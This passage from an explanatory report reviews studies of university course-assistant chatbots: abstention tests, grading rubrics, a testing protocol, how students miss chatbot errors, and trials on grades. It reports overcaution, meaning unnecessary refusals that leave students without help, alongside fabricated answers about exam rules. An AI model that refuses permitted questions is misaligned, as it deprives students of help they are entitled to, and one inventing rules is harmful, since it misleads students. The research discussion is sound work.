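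The questions are still useful, since they are public and cover 36 subjects. But the writers were paid workers who had just read the syllabus and were looking for something it left out. Students usually ask because they haven't read it, or because they can't find something they assume is there.

In *Learning with Caution*, Raj, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models that students or developers might run themselves. They used SQuAD 2.0, a well-known reading test from 2018 that gives the model a passage and a question. People wrote some of the questions to look answerable even though the passage doesn't contain the answer.

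| Model | Unanswerable questions recognised | Word overlap with the reference on answerable questions (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.5% | 0.807 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.4% | 0.530 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.4% | 0.786 |
| Falcon3 7B | 74.8% | 0.406 |

Falcon3 was the best at recognising unanswerable questions and the worst at answering answerable ones, much like Llama 3.1 8B in the Marcel test. Models abstained by leaving the answer field empty, so one that often left it empty for any reason would score well on the unanswerable questions. Falcon3's low word overlap suggests this may have happened.

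SQuAD 2.0 is too unlike a course to support the specific risk that Raj and colleagues infer from the average of 53.5%, a 47% chance that students get a fabricated answer when the material lacks the information. Each question comes with one short passage that is always on the right topic, so the model never has to deal with a failed search, last year's syllabus or two documents that disagree. It only has to establish that the answer is missing from that passage, while a course assistant has to rule out a whole semester's material. The questions are also complete sentences that make sense on their own, unlike many that students type.

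Models may also have memorised the test questions. The researchers chose validation questions to avoid any that the models had trained on, but the validation questions have been public for years too. Doing well on SQuAD 2.0 therefore doesn't show that a model would decline a question about formula sheets, though a low score is still a good reason to distrust it.

### When graders reject a correct refusal

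Even when a test's questions are good, the grading can go wrong. In the Poznań study of a short machine learning course, a student asked, "What is an edge case in machine learning?" Neither the course nor the added Wikipedia definitions covered the term, and all three versions of the assistant declined to answer. One replied that the context contained no passages "that could be quoted as a valid answer". The graders marked all three refusals inadequate.

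Marciniak and colleagues consider the refusal correct in principle, but suggest that the graders wanted a more helpful explanation, such as that the topic "falls outside the scope of the course". The odd wording probably arose because the assistant sorts questions by type and instructs the model to reply only with quotations when a request needs a precise definition. Students don't know this and may not know what "the context" refers to.

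The graders' objection was reasonable, because the reply gave the student no next step. But they could only choose between "yes", "no" and "don't know", so the results put a correct but unhelpful refusal in the same category as an invented definition. A team that tried to raise this score might make the assistant guess more often.

Automatic scores can have the same flaw. Li and Iwata point out that a common relevance measure, which compares the meaning of the reply with that of the question, can score a correct "I do not know" low and a plausible made-up answer high.

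A better rubric scores the decision and the explanation separately. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) does this for maths problems, reporting how often a model abstains on unanswerable questions, how often it gives the right reason, and how often it gets answerable questions right. The reason matters in a course too. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a system whose refusals distinguish a missing topic from one that is present but lacks the required detail.

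What counts as a good reply also depends on the kind of question. Peng and colleagues write separate criteria for each category. For a vague request, they accept a refusal, a request for clarification or a reply that covers several meanings. For a request that a text-only system can't fulfil, such as one for a photo, they accept only a reply that explains this limit. A rubric for the statistics course could look like this:

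| Question | Full credit | Partial credit | No credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula sheet | Reports that the syllabus has no rule and sends the student to the instructor | "I can't answer this from the context" | Any rule, even with a hedge such as "usually" |
| Bootstrapping | Strict policy: explains that the material doesn't cover it. Permissive policy: a correct, labelled explanation | Permissive policy: a correct explanation without a label | A wrong explanation, or one with an invented citation |
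| "When is it due?", with three assignments open | Asks which one, or lists all three dates | Declines without asking | Gives one date as if it were the only one |
| Weight of the second midterm | Points out that the syllabus lists only one midterm | "I don't know" | Gives a percentage |

Some questions need two scores because they have two parts, and an assistant can get either one wrong. For example, a student might ask, "What is the sample variance, and will it be on the exam?" The lecture covers the first part but may not cover the second. *MTRAG* (2025), the predecessor of *MTRAG-UN*, labels such questions "partially answerable".

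If a language model applies the rubric, people should specifically check how it grades refusals. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that weaker LLM judges often misclassified an unnecessary refusal as a vaguer fault, such as evasion.

### A protocol for a course team

A university with time to prepare 200 questions for one course could sensibly write 100 answerable questions, covering logistics, concepts and worked problems, and 100 unanswerable ones, with 25 each of real gaps, near misses, false premises and deleted passages. Vague questions need a small separate set, because the best reply is often a clarifying question. The team should report a score for each type. At an abstention rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 9 points for all 100 unanswerable questions and 18 points for each group of 25. The group scores can therefore reveal a serious weakness, such as an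 abstention rate of 40% on near misses compared with 90% on false premises, but not small differences.

The team should publish the number of questions alongside each percentage and set its minimum standards before seeing the results. Those standards should be stricter for questions about exam rules than for questions about definitions.

Each question should then go through three versions of the search:

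1. With live retrieval, the assistant runs exactly as it would for a student.
2. With fixed retrieval, the team saves the passages from one search and gives every candidate model the same ones. Any difference in the replies then comes from the model or its instructions.
3. With ideal retrieval, a person chooses the passages. For unanswerable questions, these should be the most closely related passages in the course, so that the test doesn't become as easy as Marcel's may have been.

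If the assistant declines an answerable question with live retrieval but answers it with ideal retrieval, the search needs improvement. If it declines both times, the problem is probably the model or its prompt. The team has to run these tests on its own documents, because the best setup can differ between collections. Peng and colleagues compared 27 combinations of search methods and other components on four collections, and none was best on all four.

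Each question needs several runs, because the same model can decline once and guess the next time. If an assistant declines the formula sheet question in four runs out of five, about one student in five who asks it will get an invented rule. An average score across questions hides this, so the team should also list every question the assistant declined in some runs but not in others. Extra runs measure this inconsistency, but they don't replace extra questions.

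Tests that use single questions also miss errors that appear later in a conversation. During Marcel's trial, follow-up questions often led the search to irrelevant documents. Rosenthal and colleagues built a test for this problem with 666 conversations, written mostly by people. For questions that made sense only with the earlier messages, their best search method found 39% of the relevant passages when it used the last message alone, and 52% when a model first rewrote that message. Nearly half of the relevant passages were still missing, so an assistant would often be right to decline based on the passages it had, even though the documents contained the answer.

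Most of the models in that test did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models held up better because they often replied that they didn't have the information. No model had done well on unanswerable questions in the original *MTRAG*. The models also had more trouble when a user questioned or misunderstood their previous answer than when the user asked a follow-up question.

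A course team can build short conversations around these weak points. After the assistant declines the formula sheet question, the student might write, "My friend said one page is fine. Is that right?" The friend's claim is not evidence, so the assistant should still send the student to the instructor. The student then asks, "And how long is it?" The syllabus gives the length of the exam, so the assistant should now answer. A test with only the message about the friend would favour an assistant that keeps refusing once it has started.

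The team also needs to repeat the test whenever the documents, the search, the prompt or the model changes. *Enhancing Learning Assistant Quality Through Automated Feedback Analysis and Systematic Testing*, by Alier-Forment, Pereira-Valera and colleagues, describes tools for this in LAMB, an open-source system for building assistants inside a university's learning platform. Users rate and comment on replies, and staff turn this feedback into test questions with examples of correct or incorrect replies. After a change, LAMB runs all the questions again, and a language model compares each new reply with the expected one and explains any differences.

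Alier-Forment and colleagues report that this made assistants more reliable and consistent, but they give no figures, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Because ratings miss mistakes that students don't notice, staff also need to add unanswerable questions.

Shapiro and Lindemann warn that developers who keep adjusting a system to the same fixed set of test conversations may improve its performance on those conversations without improving it on others. One solution is to hold back a quarter of the questions and use them only to test a new version before it goes live.

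The expected replies also need updating when the course materials change. If the instructor adds a line to the syllabus on Monday saying that students may bring one handwritten sheet, the formula sheet question becomes answerable. An assistant that passed on Friday by declining to answer should now fail if it declines again.

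## What happens to students when safeguards fail or refuse?

Students miss most of a tutoring assistant's mistakes, even when they are paid to look for them. In one experiment, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error planted by the researchers, and they got fewer than a third of the practice problems right, compared with more than 60% for learners who saw no errors. The evidence on refusals is less direct, but it suggests that referring students to the instructor works poorly for those who avoid asking instructors for help.

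### When every piece of feedback is wrong

Pardos and Bhandari removed ChatGPT's faulty hints before learners saw them in their experiment, but Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues left the errors in for *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025). They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them twelve problems on an open-source maths tutoring platform. One group received no feedback. The other three groups received language-model feedback that was, respectively, always correct, wrong half the time and always wrong.

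Steinbach and colleagues report that learners with correct feedback improved significantly between the first test and the second, as did learners whose feedback was always wrong. Both groups improved significantly more than the group with no feedback. They report no such improvement for learners whose feedback was wrong half the time.

The researchers think the learners who received only wrong feedback noticed the errors and worked harder to make sense of the problems. These learners spent longer on the tasks than the group without feedback and were more confused. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners rated it, and those who knew more at the start were better at recognising the errors. The explanation fits these results, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

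It also has some precedent. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, cite earlier research in which students gained a deeper understanding from correcting wrong solutions than from studying only right ones. But a student asked to correct a solution knows it is wrong.

A real assistant is much harder to distrust than one that is always wrong. Of the four groups, the one given half-wrong feedback comes closest to real use, and it was the one without a significant gain. But with only about 63 learners per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

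The second test in each lesson also repeated the questions from the first, so the gains may not extend to new problems or last until an exam. The extra effort could help only because the subject was mathematics. Learners can work out that a mathematical step is wrong, but they can't correct a wrong deadline by thinking harder about it.

The study's published summary contradicts itself on whether learners found the wrong feedback more useful or less, so that result is best ignored.

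### Errors that students don't notice

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, ran a study in a setting closer to a real course. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic learners were studying. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could freely consult the chatbot, an online textbook or a search engine. Every chatbot answer had a button for reporting a problem, and participants earned a small bonus for using it.

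The figures appear in *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a news release from Stevens Institute of Technology, where Li teaches. Learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors averaged 25% to 30% on the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for a group that encountered none. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their ability.

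Some learners may have noticed errors without reporting them, so they probably noticed slightly more than 15% of the errors. The practice scores suggest that most learners did miss them. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but only a large difference would explain a gap of 30 points or more.

Interviews and surveys showed why the textbook didn't help. Many learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew, and beginners know too little to notice many conflicts. Others assumed that the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. Learners who trusted it less reported its errors more often. Non-native English speakers and people who had rarely used chatbots were less likely to report errors. The drop in practice scores was larger for women and for learners who knew less about statistics.

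Students who catch 15% of errors can't replace an automatic check. In the earlier filter example, ten of the 100 drafts were wrong, and the filter stopped seven of them. These students would notice one or two.

These results are compatible with those of Steinbach and colleagues, who compared wrong feedback with no feedback, whereas Li, Song and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that didn't. A faulty chatbot could help learners less than an accurate one and still be better than no feedback, at least for problems they can work out themselves.

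Li recommends keeping chatbots away from students who are first learning a concept, and introducing them once students know the basics and are revising for a test. That would reduce the harm from errors but also withhold help when students have the most questions.

### Do warnings and citations help?

Nagashima and colleagues tested the kind of general warning about mistakes that many chatbots display. At a school in Tokyo, 252 seventh-graders practised simultaneous equations with a program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. In each of seven classes, twelve randomly chosen pupils were told in a message that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others were only asked to read his messages carefully.

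Pupils who saw the warning requested about 45% more hints per step than the others (1.09 versus 0.75). Their error rate and time per step did not differ significantly.

People had written all of Maddox's hints in advance, and none were wrong, so the experiment can't show whether a warning helps pupils catch a bad hint. The extra requests may have come from pupils who doubted Maddox, doubted themselves, or were clicking through to get the answer. Even for a pupil who wanted to double-check, a second hint from the same source is not an independent check.

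*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the statistics study, tested two changes to the chatbot's style. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Shorter answers helped learners spot logical errors but didn't make them more likely to consult other sources. Li, Song and colleagues conclude that the expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners who stop relying on the chatbot need something else to keep them engaged.

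If every answer carries a warning, students can't use it to decide which answers to check. In the filter example, a selective label like Jill Watson's would cut the answers to check from 100 to 16, seven of which are wrong. Neither of these experiments tested a selective warning, so they don't show whether students would act on one.

Citations also help only if students are willing to check them. The learners in the first statistics study had a textbook, a search engine and a financial incentive, and most still missed the errors. A link to the exact page would make checking quicker, but a student who doesn't doubt the answer has no reason to open it. The students who tried Beacon said that references increased their trust, which can happen even if nobody opens them.

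A university can measure part of this itself by logging how often students open the cited pages, separately for answers with and without a warning. A rate near zero would mean that the citations were protecting almost no one, though a high rate wouldn't prove that students had read the pages carefully.

### What students do after a refusal

When the assistant declines a question, the student can rephrase it, look through the slides, ask a member of staff, try a general chatbot or give up. How strict an assistant should be depends heavily on how many students choose each option, and the best usage data here give only clues about that.

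The most detailed findings come from *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of an LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant* (Kweon, Nam and colleagues, 2025), which describes an assistant used in a 14-week introduction to AI programming at KAIST, a South Korean university. Of the course's 477 graduate students, 472 agreed to take part in the research. The assistant used GPT-4o mini and retrieved the five most relevant passages for each question, but its prompt allowed it to answer without them.

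About half the students (235) used it, and they asked 3,869 questions. Just 59 students asked 78% of those. All students had to complete surveys before, during and after the deployment, and these are the average ratings from those who used the assistant:

| | Before | During | After | Human instructors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.54 | 3.96 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.44 | 3.51 | 4.38 |
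| Comfort asking, compared with human staff (−1 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | – |

Students' trust in the assistant rose over the semester but stayed well below their trust in human instructors. Kweon and colleagues did not grade the assistant's answers, so it isn't clear how much trust it deserved. Among the 128 students who asked at least five questions, ten reported wrong or made-up answers and 69 reported no problems of any kind. Many more may have received such answers without noticing, since learners in the statistics study caught so few errors.

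The students who relied on the assistant most may also have been the least able to catch its mistakes. Students with no coding experience averaged 62.2 questions, compared with 11.2 for beginners and 4.5 for advanced programmers. A few heavy users could account for much of the 62.2 average, since one student asked 375 questions, but the number of questions fell steadily as experience rose.

The average helpfulness rating fell because of the 107 students who asked fewer than five questions. Their rating dropped from 3.72 to 3.26, while regular users' ratings rose. Kweon and colleagues suggest that the occasional users had expected something closer to human support. A poor answer or an unhelpful refusal early on may also have put them off. If so, an unnecessary refusal in a student's first few questions would do more harm than one later in the course.

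Referring students to staff is a problem when they are reluctant to ask for help. In the first survey, 58% said they had held back from asking a human instructor because they felt uncomfortable, didn't want to be a burden or feared that the question was silly. These students later used the assistant more than the others (13.2 questions on average, compared with 7.8). If the assistant refers them to the instructor, they have to approach the person they were avoiding. Pressing a button that forwards the question, like the one in CertiQA, is easier.

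Staff would also need time to answer those questions. In the previous year, students on the same course asked staff 144 questions through an online platform. If the assistant had passed 10% of its questions to staff, they would have received about 387, nearly three times as many.

That leaves general chatbots, which almost all students already use. Some KAIST students complained that the assistant kept too closely to the course material and left out wider context, though its prompt didn't require this. Such students can get a fuller explanation from ChatGPT in seconds, and it will probably be good for a standard concept such as bootstrapping.

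When a question is about an exam rule, asking a general chatbot after a refusal defeats the safeguard. Suppose 100 students ask whether they can bring a formula sheet, and the course assistant correctly refers all of them to the instructor. If 40 of them ask a general chatbot instead and it guesses "one sheet, both sides", they get an invented rule anyway. The instructor would never find out, and the course assistant's logs would show only 100 correct refusals.

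KAIST's researchers didn't measure how students reacted to refusals. A course team can check logs to see whether a student rephrased a question or forwarded it, but it would have to ask students whether they turned to a general chatbot. The team could also randomly vary the wording of the refusal and see which version leads more students to a correct answer.

### A course assistant and lower grades

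An assistant can also affect a course in ways that have little to do with the accuracy of its answers. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, The Hechinger Report, November 2026) describes a trial at the University of Maryland that found lower grades in classes with an AI assistant. The university wanted evidence before it offered the tool to all 40,000 students.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report the trial, which involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose 15 of the 30 to add the assistant. The assistant was based on GPT-4o and retrieved passages from materials the instructor had selected.

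The clearest results come from comparisons between sections of the same course:

| Outcome | Effect of access, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 |
| Views of course pages | −0.37 |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 |

A drop of 0.37 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. When the researchers also included groups of merely similar courses, the estimated effect on grades was smaller (−0.29) and the evidence for it was weaker. The estimated loss for first-generation students was more than twice that for other students.

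Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant drew students away from existing learning activities. Some of this is harmless, since a student who asks the assistant about a deadline doesn't need to open the syllabus. But the participation measure counts discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, which no assistant should replace. In classes with the assistant, students who used it were more likely than students who didn't to report asking the instructor fewer questions.

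Wrong answers are unlikely to explain the drop in grades, because few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever tried it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If that 15% accounted for the whole drop of 0.37 standard deviations, their grades would have fallen by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15), enough to move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class.

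Bartanen thinks this is reason enough to doubt the findings. He also objects to calling the tool a tutor. The tool gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards the answer instead at the end of the term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

*Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a blog post strongly opposed to AI in schools, reports that grades were also lower among students who never used the assistant. If the assistant did lower their grades, it must have changed their behaviour indirectly. An official assistant may have made AI seem more acceptable, leading students to do more of their coursework with other chatbots. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the researchers noted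 that students had access to other chatbots.

Chance differences between instructors could also explain part of the result. The researchers randomised the 30 instructors rather than their 2,379 students, so a few strict markers in one group could shift that group's average grade. Recorded participation would also be lower in classes where the instructor set fewer online quizzes, whatever the students did. Maryland's provost told Palmer that the study had produced no clear findings, and the university has put the wider launch on hold.

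Other trials have had different results. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave an AI tutor to some of 334 university students preparing for an exam with a financial reward. Access raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read the textbook first. These students had a set study period and a reason to use it well, whereas the Maryland students could ignore the assistant all term.

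*A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested a retrieval-based tutor in an introductory marketing course. Access to the tutor made no significant difference to students' performance, interest or confidence, and students who used it more did no better than those who used it less.

How an assistant fits into the course may matter more than how well it answers. *Let's Chat* (2026) describes an older kind of chatbot that sent messages to students in large courses instead of generating answers. The chatbot raised final grades and led more students to use support such as tutoring, almost the opposite of what happened at Maryland.

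Barshay contrasts the Maryland trial with a study of Goblins, a maths practice website where teachers assign problems and an AI tutor helps pupils solve them. Half of the 6,000 middle-school pupils in the study solved at least two problems a week. They scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used the site less, although they may simply have been more motivated.

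None of these trials varied how accurate the assistant was, so they can't show how a better support check would affect grades. A university could test this by giving every section the same assistant and turning the check on in a randomly chosen half. But at Maryland's level of use, only about 12 students in a class of 80 would open the assistant. If one answer in ten was wrong, most of those 12 might never see a mistake, and even a perfect check would barely change the class's average grade.
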